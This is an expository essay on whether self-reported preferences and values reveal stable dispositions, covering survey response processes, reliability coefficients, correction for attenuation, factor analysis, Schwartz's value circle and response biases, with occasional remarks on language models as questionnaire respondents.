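# Whether self-reported preferences and values reveal stable underlying dispositions

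## What it would mean for an answer to reveal a disposition

Self-reports are people's descriptions of their own attitudes, values, preferences or behaviour. Psychologists use them to study personality, pollsters to study opinion, and some economists to study how people feel about risk. They are cheap to collect, and for many questions no better evidence is available. But treating them as evidence about the person means inferring from an answer given on one occasion that the person has a tendency that existed before the question and will outlast it. Researchers have argued over that inference in humans for decades, and now face it again with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also answer questionnaires.

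Respondents to the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running survey of German households, answer the question "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" on a scale from 0 (risk averse) to 10 (fully prepared to take risks). Suppose a woman ticks 7.

*Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analysed the answers of some 22,000 adults in the panel's 2004 wave. The mean was 4.42, the most common answer was 5, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) was about 2.4. Her 7 is about one standard deviation above the mean, so she rated herself as more willing to take risks than most Germans rate themselves.

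Beyond that comparison, it is less clear what her answer reveals. Only the ends of the scale are labeled, and the item doesn't specify any stakes or odds. Dohmen and colleagues point out that answers could also depend on how risky people believe the world is, not only on their willingness to take risks. She may also have been in a good mood, or may like to think of herself as bold.

### Tendencies, states and preferences

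A disposition is a tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, and it exists even when it is not being exercised. A glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is breaking it. To say that the woman is disposed to take risks is to claim that, if offered a better-paid job with less security, she would be more likely than most people to accept. Observers can't see this tendency directly. They see only what she does when some of the relevant conditions arise, and they have to decide how wide a range of conditions the claim covers. She might take risks with money but not when driving, which is presumably why the SOEP also asks separately about driving, finances, leisure, work, health and trust in other people.

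We can't tell from a single rating whether it reflects a stable disposition or a passing state, because either can produce the same number. Suppose someone ticks 7 because she had good news that morning, but would have ticked 5 on an ordinary day. Her 7 accurately reports how she felt, but it is a poor guide to how she will feel next year.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular object, person or policy, such as a speed limit. A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that a person ranks against other goals across situations. Either may reflect a disposition, though someone can also express an attitude to a policy they have only just heard of.

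Researchers distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. A stated preference, such as an answer to the risk item, is a ranking or choice that a person declares without having to face the result. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from choices whose results the chooser does face. Dohmen and colleagues obtained revealed preferences by having people choose between a fifty-fifty chance of winning 300 euros and a certain sum that rose in steps of 10 euros, with a real chance of payment at the end. They measured caution by the sum at which a person gave up the gamble, so someone who switched at 80 euros was more cautious in this task than someone who held out for 140.

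### How an answer comes about

In the standard account, people answer a survey question by understanding it, retrieving relevant material from memory, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the options on offer. Any of these four steps can go wrong. Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski describe the account at length in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000).

People most clearly misunderstand a question when its topic is unfamiliar. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the American Congress. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. Respondents apparently guessed from the earlier questions that the bill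 was meant to fight inflation, and gave their opinion of fighting inflation. In a replication with another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect. Even with a familiar word like "risk", one respondent may think of shares and another of mountaineering.

At the retrieval step, people draw on a sample of memories that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) put the risk item to 3,493 people in Germany and then asked what they had been thinking of. Participants mentioned cars 278 times and smoking 7 times. Among those who named a codeable risk, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and only 2% risks they had avoided. Avoiding a risk, such as by taking a taxi home at night instead of walking down a dark street, leaves little to remember, so cautious people may have less to go on when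 judging their own caution.

Next the respondent has to weigh and combine what came to mind, usually against a standard of comparison, which the question itself can supply. Schwarz, in *Measurement*, reports a German study of television viewing in which 37.5% of respondents claimed to watch more than two and a half hours a day when the options ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 4 hours", but 16.2% claimed this when the options ran from half an hour to "more than 2 1/2 hours". Respondents took the middle of the scale to be normal and placed themselves relative to it.

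Finally, respondents have to turn their judgement into one of the available answers. Two people with the same view of themselves may differ over whether that view is a 6 or an 8. Respondents also adjust their answers to fit earlier ones or to look good, and some report an opinion to avoid admitting that they have none.

The four steps show where errors can enter, but respondents don't always complete them. Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues note in *Background Papers* that people sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. Tourangeau (2018) acknowledges in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that the account neglected motivational and social sources of error. It is also hard to find out which step causes the most error. A small pilot, *Surveying the quality of bereavement support within a service setting*, counted 52 difficulties of comprehension,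 18 of judgement, 15 of response and only 4 of retrieval. Interviewing by telephone made comprehension harder, and the retrieval count is probably too low because respondents rarely notice that they have forgotten something. Questions also differ greatly in how much difficulty they cause. Olson, Smyth and Ganshert (2018) studied six kinds of respondent behaviour in a telephone survey and found that most of the variation was between questions, with less between respondents.

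Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that an attitude can stay unchanged in memory while the answers based on it vary, because each answer draws on a new sample of what is in memory. This is the most important consequence of their account for inferring a disposition from answers. Someone with no settled view will also give very steady answers if they reach for the same cliché each time.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

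Most of the evidence consists of correlation coefficients. Suppose five people answer the risk item in March and again in April, and their mean answer is 5 both times.

| Person | March | April | March minus mean | April minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

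The products are positive when a person is on the same side of the mean both times, and here they add up to 16. To put that sum on a fixed scale, divide it by the square root of (the sum of the squared March deviations, 20, times the sum of the squared April deviations, 16). In symbols:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 16 / √320 ≈ 0.89

The coefficient r runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the points lie exactly on a rising line). Its square is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here about 80%. Real figures are often far lower. Arslan and colleagues had coders read what respondents wrote about their risks, typically about ten words, and guess the number each respondent had ticked. The guesses were well above chance, but they correlated with the actual answers at 0.27, which accounts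 for about 7% of the variation.

Because r measures people's positions relative to each other, it is unaffected by a shift of the whole group. If every April answer were two points higher, r would still be 0.89. It also can't be calculated without differences between respondents. If all five people had ticked 5 on both occasions, r would be undefined, even though nobody's answer had changed.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. Dohmen and colleagues found that taller people describe themselves as more willing to take risks, even after allowing for age and sex. If a researcher recorded people's height and called it "willingness to take risks", the score would be very reliable and would correlate with answers to the risk item,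 but it would still measure height.

### Three readings of the same 7

On a trait reading, the woman has a lasting level of willingness to take risks, and her answer is that level plus some error. If the error is random, it cancels out over many answers, so asking her more questions improves the measurement. Dohmen and colleagues found that answers about driving, money, health and the other areas were strongly but not perfectly correlated, which suggested to them a common underlying risk trait. According to Josef, Richter and colleagues, such a trait would have to capture differences between individuals across domains, measures and time.

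Schwarz argues instead that people rarely have a ready-made answer to retrieve, so they form one on the spot from whatever is accessible at that moment. Repeating the question then helps less than it seems to. If the woman answers ten times after the same preceding questions, the same influence may enter all ten answers, and averaging will not remove it. The extreme case is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. Tourangeau and colleagues describe such a respondent as picking one or two salient items, perhaps a cliché, and working out an opinion from those. They contrast this with people who hold passionate or well-practised views and can retrieve an evaluation. Which reading is right may therefore vary between respondents, and between issues such as an obscure bill and abortion.

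These two readings are closer than their advocates sometimes suggest. Nearly everyone accepts that people do some computing when they answer. The important question is whether they draw on the same material each time. Arslan and colleagues found that most of their respondents thought of their own past experiences and behaviour, and often of marriages, careers and house purchases. Because memories like those are stable, an answer assembled from them on the spot could be quite stable too.

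Many economists have held a third view, that answers of this kind are cheap talk. Respondents gain or lose nothing by answering 7, so they have no incentive to be accurate. Dohmen and colleagues list self-serving bias, inattention, and strategic motives as reasons an answer might be wrong. On this view, researchers should instead observe choices with real consequences. The worry about strategic motives is plainly right in some settings. Arslan and colleagues concede that an applicant for a job as a financial manager could hide a taste for risk, but they add that the same applicant could fake a laboratory gamble, where the stakes are usually low.

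Their more interesting reply is that the same act can reveal different things about a person. It may be a risk taken willingly, an impulse regretted at once, a last resort, or something easy for a person with the skill. The person who acted usually has some idea which it was, but an observer often does not. If that is right, choices need interpreting as much as answers do, and a choice that conflicts with an answer does not by itself show that the answer was wrong. Whether choices predict behaviour any better than answers is an empirical question, and laboratory gambles have predicted it less well than the cheap-talk view would suggest.

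### Four tests

Each reading implies something different about what should happen when researchers go back for more data. Four tests bear on whether an answer reveals a disposition:

1. It repeats: the same person, asked again under similar conditions, gives much the same answer.
2. It coheres: it goes together with answers to related questions, and does so because of the supposed tendency.
3. It persists: people keep their relative positions over months and years.
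4. It predicts: it goes with what people do in settings other than the questionnaire.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Repetition over a short interval may reflect only memory, since a respondent who recalls ticking 7 can tick it again. As a related precaution, Dohmen and colleagues placed 85 questions and more than 20 minutes between the risk item and their lottery, so that nobody would choose boldly just to match an earlier answer. If a respondent misunderstands a question, their answer may be perfectly repeatable and still not fit with anything else they believe.

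Answers can agree with each other without reflecting a shared disposition. The SOEP's questions about risk in driving, money and health share a format and a 0-to-10 scale, so a person who favors high numbers will give similar answers whatever their appetite for risk. Context can also hide agreement. Effortmark's *Book review* of the Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski volume describes an experiment in which people rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life. The two ratings were more alike when the questions appeared in separate questionnaires than when they appeared side by side, apparently because respondents assumed that adjacent questions must be asking for different things. Even agreement that doesn't come from the format may be temporary, if a good mood raised all of a person's answers that day.

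If someone gives the same answers for years, passing moods can't explain them, but a stable self-image still could. A man may think of himself as a daredevil from age twenty to seventy and answer accordingly, even though he is cautious enough to insure everything he owns.

Prediction is the hardest of the four tests to pass by accident, but passing it is not proof. Even height would pass to some degree if taller people take more risks. And if people work out their 7 by looking back over what they have done, as Arslan and colleagues suggest, the answer may predict future conduct mainly because past conduct does. The answer would then be a well-informed summary of their record, which is good evidence about a disposition but not a direct view of one. A failed prediction is ambiguous too. If a woman changes careers twice but never buys a lottery ticket, her 7 may still be right, because a disposition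 is a tendency under certain conditions.

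## How reliability is measured and what it leaves out

Whether an answer repeats is the easiest of the four tests to express as a number, and it is often the only one a researcher reports. Psychologists can't ask the woman who ticked 7 the same question hundreds of times to see how much her answers vary, so they estimate the variation from many people who each answer twice or answer several similar items. These estimates are based on classical test theory, which grew out of work that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

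### True scores and errors

The theory splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The term "true score" is misleading because a true score includes any constant bias. *Part II*, an article by Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) on the uses of reliability coefficients, defines it as the average of a person's scores over hypothetical independent repetitions of the same measurement. It is therefore specific to the person, the test and the conditions, and only variation between repetitions counts as error. Suppose a woman likes to seem bold and adds two points whenever anyone asks her about risk. If her answers average 7 over endless repetitions, her true score is 7, even though someone with the same appetite for risk and no wish to impress would average 5.

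Errors defined in this way average zero and don't correlate with true scores. The variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is therefore the sum of two parts, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

In the German panel, answers to the risk item had a standard deviation of about 2.4, or a variance of about 5.76. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's answers varied around their own average with a standard deviation of 1.2, or a variance of 1.44. The item's reliability would then be 1 − 1.44/5.76 = 0.75.

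Researchers never observe T or E, but they can estimate the ratio var(T)/var(X) if they have two measurements with the same true scores, equal variances and independent errors. Independent errors add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, so the covariance equals var(T). Dividing it by var(X) gives the correlation between the two measurements, which therefore equals the reliability.

A second measurement that meets these conditions is hard to find because answering once can change how a person answers again. *Scale validation in applied health research* repeats the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's point that questionnaire items could be identical replications only if respondents returned completely to their earlier state after each answer. Every practical method compromises on this requirement, and the methods differ in what they use as the repetition.

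### Cronbach's alpha

The commonest method needs only one sitting. Researchers ask several questions about the same supposed tendency and treat each as a small repetition of the others. Cronbach's alpha, in its standardised form, then depends on just the number of items k and their mean correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten items with a mean correlation of .30 have a reliability of 3/3.7, or .81. Four items with the same mean correlation have a reliability of 1.2/1.9, or .63. The longer questionnaire is more reliable because whatever the items share adds up in the total score, while independent errors partly cancel.

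If 100 items have a mean correlation of .05, one item typically accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in another, so the items are barely related. Yet alpha is 5/5.95, or .84, which is higher than for the ten items that correlate six times as strongly. If someone drew up another hundred items of the same mixed kind, people's totals on the two sets would correlate at about .84, but that doesn't show that the hundred items measure one thing.

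*Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, cites a calculation by Cortina that makes the same point with three unrelated dimensions. If items correlate at .30 within a dimension and not at all across dimensions, six items give an alpha of .28 and eighteen give .64, although both sets measure three separate things. The review also warns that an alpha above .90 should raise suspicion, because authors can reach it by repeating nearly the same question. Anyone who agrees with "I am willing to take risks" will presumably agree with "I don't mind taking risks", and the agreement shows mainly that they understood both sentences.

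Alpha can also greatly underestimate reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. Alpha is close to zero because the three are nearly unrelated, but the total's reliability is close to 1 because each person's total would hardly change on a second measurement. In classical test theory alpha is a lower bound on reliability, and Sijtsma and Pfadt defend it only as that. Alpha depends on the average covariance between items and not on how the covariances are distributed, so it cannot show whether there is one dimension or several.

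Some critics object that alpha can exceed the reliability when errors on different items are correlated. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that correlated errors are inconsistent with the theory that makes alpha a lower bound on reliability. The dispute matters less than it seems to for anyone interested in dispositions, because a good mood that lifts all of some respondents' answers will raise alpha whether or not the mood is called error.

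### Half tests, second sittings and the intraclass correlation

Before alpha took over in the 1950s, researchers usually split a questionnaire into two halves and correlated people's totals on the halves. That correlation understates the reliability of the whole, since each half has only half the items. The Spearman-Brown formula makes up the difference:

reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

If the two halves of a questionnaire correlate at .60, the full questionnaire has an estimated reliability of 1.2/1.6 = .75. More generally, if a test with reliability r is made n times as long, its estimated reliability is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which has the same form as standardised alpha. Different ways of splitting a questionnaire give slightly different estimates, so researchers now often average over many random splits.

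The formula is also useful for planning. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, used it to estimate how many people must rate each item for the average rating to reach a reliability of .90: about 14 for items presented out of context and 25 to 29 for items in context. Such forecasts assume that the extra raters or items are as good as the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Errors are not independent when a mood affects every answer in a sitting.

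To detect the influence of moods, researchers have to retest the same people on another day and compute a test-retest correlation. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, more than 250 people completed a battery of tasks over several days. Reliability improved with more trials, but the study concludes that assessing trait-like stability may require data from more than one session.

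Retesting also has limits. Respondents may repeat answers they remember. Some may really have changed between tests, which lowers the correlation just as measurement error does, and researchers need several waves of data to separate the two. An ordinary correlation stays the same if everyone's answers shift by the same amount.

An intraclass correlation (ICC) can take that last kind of change into account. There are several versions. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use one that measures absolute agreement:

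ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

For the five people in the March and April table, the variance between people is 4, the error variance is 0.5, and there is no shift between sessions. The ICC is therefore 4/4.5 = .89, the same as the ordinary correlation. If every April answer were two points higher, the variance between sessions would rise to 1.9 and the ICC would fall to 4/6.4, or about .63, but the ordinary correlation would not change. The right figure depends on the question. A researcher can ignore the shift when asking whether the boldest person in March is still the boldest in April, but not when asking whether a 7 still means the same thing.

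| Method | What serves as the repetition | What counts as error | What passes for true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, split halves | Other items in the same sitting | Slips and quirks of single items | That day's mood, a habit of agreeing, constant bias |
| Test-retest correlation | The same items on another day | Slips, passing moods, real change in some people | Remembered answers, constant bias |
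| ICC for absolute agreement | The same items on another day | All of these, and any shift of the whole group | Remembered answers, constant bias |

### The same measure in a different population

Since reliability is a ratio, it can be low for two reasons. Either the measurement is noisy, or the people measured hardly differ.

Hedge and colleagues gave students a set of laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, students indicated which way an arrow pointed while other arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. In the first study, reaction times with matching arrows had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and an ICC of .74. The slowdown caused by conflicting arrows was measured more precisely, with a typical error of 15 milliseconds, but less reliably, with an ICC of only .40. Ignoring shifts between sessions, these figures imply that the students' true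 reaction times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true slowdowns had one of only about 12. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount when the arrows conflict, so the effect is easy to replicate but poor at distinguishing one person from another.

The students also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire on both occasions, and the ICCs of its five scales ranged from .70 to .91 across the three studies. Designers of such questionnaires choose items that distinguish between people, so a self-report can easily be more reliable than a task without being a better measure of the tendency that both are supposed to capture.

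Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes absolute reliability, the amount of noise, from relative reliability, the ratio of true-score variance to total variance. He points out that the ratio can be lower among university students than among people of the same age in general, because students are more alike. The reliability of the risk item likewise depends on who answers it. With the illustrative error variance of 1.44, true scores in the German population have a variance of 4.32 and the reliability is .75. In a skydiving club where true scores have a variance of only 0.36, the same question with the same error variance would have a reliability of .20.

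*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares survey results from many societies with ratings that language models gave for the same societies. For some scenarios, a model gave every society the same rating. Those ratings were perfectly consistent, but the researchers could not estimate their reliability without variation between societies. They had to leave those scenarios out of the noise-corrected average.

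### Correcting for attenuation

Noise in two measures makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between the underlying true scores. Spearman worked out by how much. If the errors are independent, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which equals the covariance of the true scores. But they do inflate the standard deviations by which one divides to get a correlation. The standard deviation of X is the standard deviation of its true scores divided by the square root of its reliability, and likewise for Y. It follows that

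observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

and dividing both sides by the square root gives the correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose a questionnaire with a reliability of .80 correlates at .20 with a measure of behaviour whose reliability is .50. To correct for the unreliability of both measures, we divide .20 by the square root of .80 × .50, which is .63, and get a correlation of .32. The correction raises the shared variation from 4% to 10%, so a critic who dismisses the questionnaire because of the .20 is partly blaming it for noise in the behavioural measure.

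The formula can also show when noise does not explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines how adding irrelevant text to a question changes language models' accuracy on it. Each of eight models had a fairly repeatable pattern of which questions were affected, with reliabilities of at least .75 on one multiple-choice benchmark, yet the patterns of different models hardly correlated. With reliabilities of .75, a true correlation of .60 would still have appeared as .45. The near-zero correlations therefore reflect real differences between the models in which questions were affected.

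### The noise ceiling

A predictor that matched everybody's true score exactly would have a reliability of 1 and a true correlation of 1 with the trait score. By the same formula, its correlation with the observed scores would be the square root of their reliability, which is called the noise ceiling. In the study of everyday norms, the ceiling was .90 on average, so even the correct averages for each society would have correlated with the survey's averages at only .90. If the predictor is noisy too, the ceiling drops to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

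The ceiling on how well a prediction can correlate with survey results is often higher than people expect. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares a language model's predictions with real survey answers. For a question-by-question measure of ideological differences, two random halves of the human sample correlated at only .35, but one model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at .47. The model's correlation can be higher because the other half-sample has sampling noise and the model's prediction does not. The ceiling for a noise-free prediction of a half-sample is the square root of .35, or about .59, well above the model's .47.

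A ceiling is also only an estimate. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, predictions exceeded the ceiling in 176 of 1,012 cases. The five participants with the lowest test-retest reliabilities accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggested that their reliability estimates, and therefore their ceilings, were too low.

### When the correction misleads

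Badly estimated reliabilities do even more damage in the correction for attenuation, where they are in the denominator. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) discusses two self-concept questionnaires that 488 sixth-graders filled in. The scores correlated at .57 and the alphas were .56 and .55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03, above the maximum possible value of 1. Allowing for uncertainty in both the alphas and the correlation, Moss gives an interval from .89 to 1. Because alpha is a lower bound on reliability, dividing by it tends to overestimate the true correlation even in a very large sample.

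When reliability is low, correcting a correlation for it turns small fluctuations in the estimates into large ones in the result. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, simulated flanker-type tasks with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of .80. The corrected correlations ranged from .38 to 1.72, and about one in ten was above 1. Rouder and colleagues explain that recruiting more people solves only part of the problem, because the number of trials per person determines how far noise lowers the uncorrected correlation. With many participants and few trials, a researcher gets a precise estimate of a correlation that is too low.

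Correlated errors are more troublesome because they can create a relation where none exists. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, analyze this problem for biological measurements, where a mistake in preparing one sample can distort the measurement of every substance in it. A respondent's mood, or a habit of agreeing with statements, does the same to questionnaires completed in one sitting. Suppose two unrelated tendencies each have a true variance of 1, and their measurements have a shared error with a variance of 0.5 and separate errors of 0.5 each. The observed scores then correlate at 0.5/2 = .25. If the researcher estimates reliability from the same sitting, the shared error is counted as true variance, and the reliability of each questionnaire comes out at 1.5/2 = .75. The "corrected" correlation is .25/.75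 = .33, although the true correlation is zero.

### What repetition cannot distinguish

A single questionnaire can improve by the usual standard, reliability, while becoming a worse measure of the trait it is named after. Suppose people's appetite for risk has a variance of 2 and their answers contain random error with a variance of 1. Reliability is then 2/3, or .67. Now suppose their answers also reflect how bold they like to appear, which has a variance of 2, is unrelated to their appetite for risk, and stays constant from one occasion to the next. Reliability rises to 4/5, or .80, but the correlation between the answers and the appetite for risk falls from .82 to .63.

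The test-retest correlation also rises when people remember their earlier answers, even though the questionnaire is no better a measure. Waiting longer between sittings weakens the memory, but it also leaves more time for people to change. Even a long wait doesn't stop people from repeating a familiar cliché. A language model that learned a stock reply in training could likewise repeat it with almost no variation, yet act differently when given a task. All these cases are consistent with the true-score model, because it defines the true score as the average over repeated answers, and a habit of answering can keep that average as stable as a disposition can.

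## Why answers correlate with each other

Dohmen and colleagues found that people's answers about taking risks with driving, money and other areas were correlated, and took this as a sign of a common risk trait. Many personality questionnaires rely on the same reasoning. But the correlations could also come from people's habits in answering questions, or from questions that mean nearly the same thing.

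### From correlations to a factor

Suppose a large sample of people rate their willingness to take risks in four areas, and their answers correlate as in this invented table.

| | Driving | Money | Leisure | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | | | |
| Money | .56 | 1 | | |
| Leisure | .48 | .42 | 1 | |
| Health | .40 | .35 | .30 | 1 |

Factor analysis tries to account for such a table with a smaller number of unobserved, or latent, variables, known as factors. With a single factor F, each answer (rescaled to have a variance of 1) becomes

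answer = λF + error

The loading λ is the correlation between the answer and the factor. If the errors are unrelated to F and to each other, two answers correlate only because both depend on F, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. We can therefore work backwards from the table. For driving,

λ² = (.56 × .48) / .42 = .64

so its loading is .80. Dividing driving's other correlations by .80 gives loadings of .70 for money, .60 for leisure and .50 for health. These four numbers reproduce all six correlations. Money and health, for example, should correlate at .70 × .50 = .35, and they do.

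With only three items, the fit would mean very little, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations perfectly. The fourth item makes the fit a real test, because four loadings then have to account for six correlations. Researchers usually have many more items and several factors, and they use statistical indices to judge whether the remaining discrepancies are small enough.

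Even a perfect fit shows only that the correlations have the pattern one common cause would produce, not what that cause is. If people differed only in how readily they agree with things, and some questions invited agreement more than others, the correlations could be identical. The researcher chooses the label "willingness to take risks" by interpreting the items.

### A common cause or mutual influence

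There may also be no common cause. Dalege, Borsboom and Van Harreveld (2016), in *Toward a formalized account of attitudes*, describe an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that influence each other. Someone who believes that snakes are dangerous becomes afraid of them, and people also tend to keep related evaluations consistent. On this account, a person's answers about snakes correlate because one reaction leads to another, and no separate "attitude to snakes" is needed to explain the correlation. *Network analysis* (2024) lists similar proposals for intelligence, personality and mental disorders.

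Correlations alone can't show whether answers share a common cause. Suppose four reactions each have their own random disturbances, all of equal size, and a change in any one reaction directly moves each of the others by an eighth as much. Every pair then correlates at about .36. A one-factor model with four loadings of .60 fits these correlations perfectly, even though the reactions have no common cause.

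The two readings differ in what should happen after an intervention. Suppose a campaign convinces drivers that speeding is dangerous. If a general appetite for risk causes their answers about both driving and money, and the campaign changes only their view of driving, their answers about money should stay the same. If the answers influence each other, some of the change should spread to their answers about money. An experiment like this would be much more informative than another factor analysis, but the campaign might also change the general appetite for risk, in which case answers about money would change under both readings.

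The network reading is compatible with stable dispositions. Reactions that support each other may be hard to change, and a person with such a network would respond to snakes in much the same way for years. But the average of her answers would summarize many connected reactions, whereas on the latent-variable reading it estimates a single underlying variable. On that reading, a researcher could replace one good item with another without changing what the questionnaire measures.

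### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (not the Schwarz of the television study) developed the most widely used questionnaires on values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) derives values from three requirements of human survival: biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the needs of groups. He originally distinguished ten values. In one questionnaire, people rate abstract terms such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives. In others, they read a description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to have a good time, and say how similar they are to that person.

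Researchers correlate the ratings across respondents and map the values using multidimensional scaling, which represents each value as a point and, as far as possible, places the most strongly correlated values closest together. The points form a rough circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to oneself), tradition, conformity, security, and back to power.

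Schwartz's explanation is that the same action can serve neighbouring values, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of those opposite. Seeking excitement is compatible with seeking independence but hard to combine with seeking safety. The theory also predicts how values relate to other variables. If religious people rate tradition especially highly, their ratings should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, down to hedonism. This is a stronger claim than saying that values form clusters, because it covers how all ten should relate to something outside the questionnaire.

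The evidence is weaker for the boundaries between values than for their order. The 57-item survey of abstract terms separated all ten values in only 30% of 49 samples, while a 21-item questionnaire did so in 79% of 71. Sample size may explain part of the gap, since every sample for the shorter questionnaire had more than 1,000 people and most of the others had 150 to 300. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide as they find useful. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) found support for dividing it into 19 values and, for the most part, for their predicted order. So it would be a mistake to treat the original list as a discovery of ten separate dispositions.

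Before correlating values with anything else, researchers usually centre the ratings by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. Suppose Anna rates security 6 and stimulation 4, with an average of 5 over all ten values, while Ben rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. Their raw ratings of both values differ, but after centring, both people have +1 for security and −1 for stimulation, so they give these two values the same relative priority. Schwartz prefers such relative scores because he thinks people act on trade-offs between values.

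Centring can change results considerably. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, cite a meta-analysis of how values relate to the Big Five personality traits. Ratings of power correlated with agreeableness, one of the five, at −.57 in centred data but only −.25 in raw data. Centring also produces some negative correlations by arithmetic alone. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so if ten values have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/9, or −.11, even if no two of them conflict.

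The circle does not depend on centring, since Borg and Bardi also found it in raw ratings once they allowed an extra dimension for each person's average rating. Across five samples, that average correlated at .978 to .995 with the largest component of the ratings. Researchers often discard the average as a habit of using high or low numbers. Borg and Bardi argue that it can also reflect a real difference between people, because someone who rates every value as unimportant may be less guided by values than others are. If they are right, centring can remove information about a disposition as well as the effect of the habit.

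The circle summarises differences between people and can mislead about individuals. If ratings of power and universalism correlated at −.40 and followed the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 37% of the people who rate power above average would also rate universalism above average. Achievement and benevolence lie on opposite sides of the circle, yet a family doctor may need both. Borg and Bardi therefore favour a method called unfolding, which places respondents and values on the same map so that each person is closest to the values they rate highest. If individuals fit such a map well, the correlations will form a circle, but they can also form a circle when individuals fit it poorly.

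### Habits of answering

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, is the simplest rival explanation to work out. Suppose appetite for risk and tidiness are unrelated. The item "I enjoy risky sports" loads .70 on appetite for risk, "I keep my desk tidy" loads .70 on tidiness, and both load .50 on agreeing. The only thing they share is the last, so they correlate at

r = .50 × .50 = .25

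With a thousand respondents, a correlation of .25 between self-reported tidiness and risk-taking would be too large to attribute to chance, and a researcher could easily come up with a theory to explain it.

Reverse-worded items help because agreeing with them counts against the trait. After reverse scoring, "I avoid risky sports" loads .70 on appetite for risk and −.50 on agreeing, so it correlates with the tidiness item at −.25. If the researcher averages the two risk items, the influence of agreeing cancels out and the average no longer correlates with tidiness, even if none of the tidiness items is reversed.

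Reversing the wording of half the items on a scale offsets people's tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, but it also lowers alpha, the usual measure of reliability. Four risk items worded in the same direction would have an alpha of .92, and their total would correlate with appetite for risk at .78. Reversing two of them would lower alpha to .73 but raise the correlation with appetite for risk to .94.

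Reversed items are imperfect because some respondents overlook a "not" and because opposites are rarely exact. Many people, for example, neither enjoy risky sports nor avoid them. When a questionnaire has no reversed items, researchers sometimes subtract each person's mean rating from their individual ratings instead. Borg and Bardi describe a study of people with little formal education in which the five factors of personality emerged clearly after this correction but not from the raw ratings. Without the correction, the researchers might have concluded that these people's personalities have a different structure.

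Differences in how people use rating scales can also make their answers correlate, even when the questions don't ask whether they agree with something. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) conclude in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* that the reported link between psychiatric symptoms and people's confidence in their own decisions may be due largely to inattention and to a general preference for one end of a scale, which affects ratings of both symptoms and confidence.

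Social desirability bias, the tendency to shift answers towards what looks good, is harder to remove. Someone who wants to seem generous will agree with "I give to charity" and disagree with "I keep my money for myself". Reversed items don't cancel this, because after reverse scoring both answers count as generous. Scores on any two admired traits, such as honesty and diligence, will then correlate if respondents differ in how much they want to impress. Researchers can measure such tendencies and correct for them, but it isn't obvious that they should. Borg and Bardi cite a longitudinal study that advised against correcting for response styles, which overlap with personality and values.

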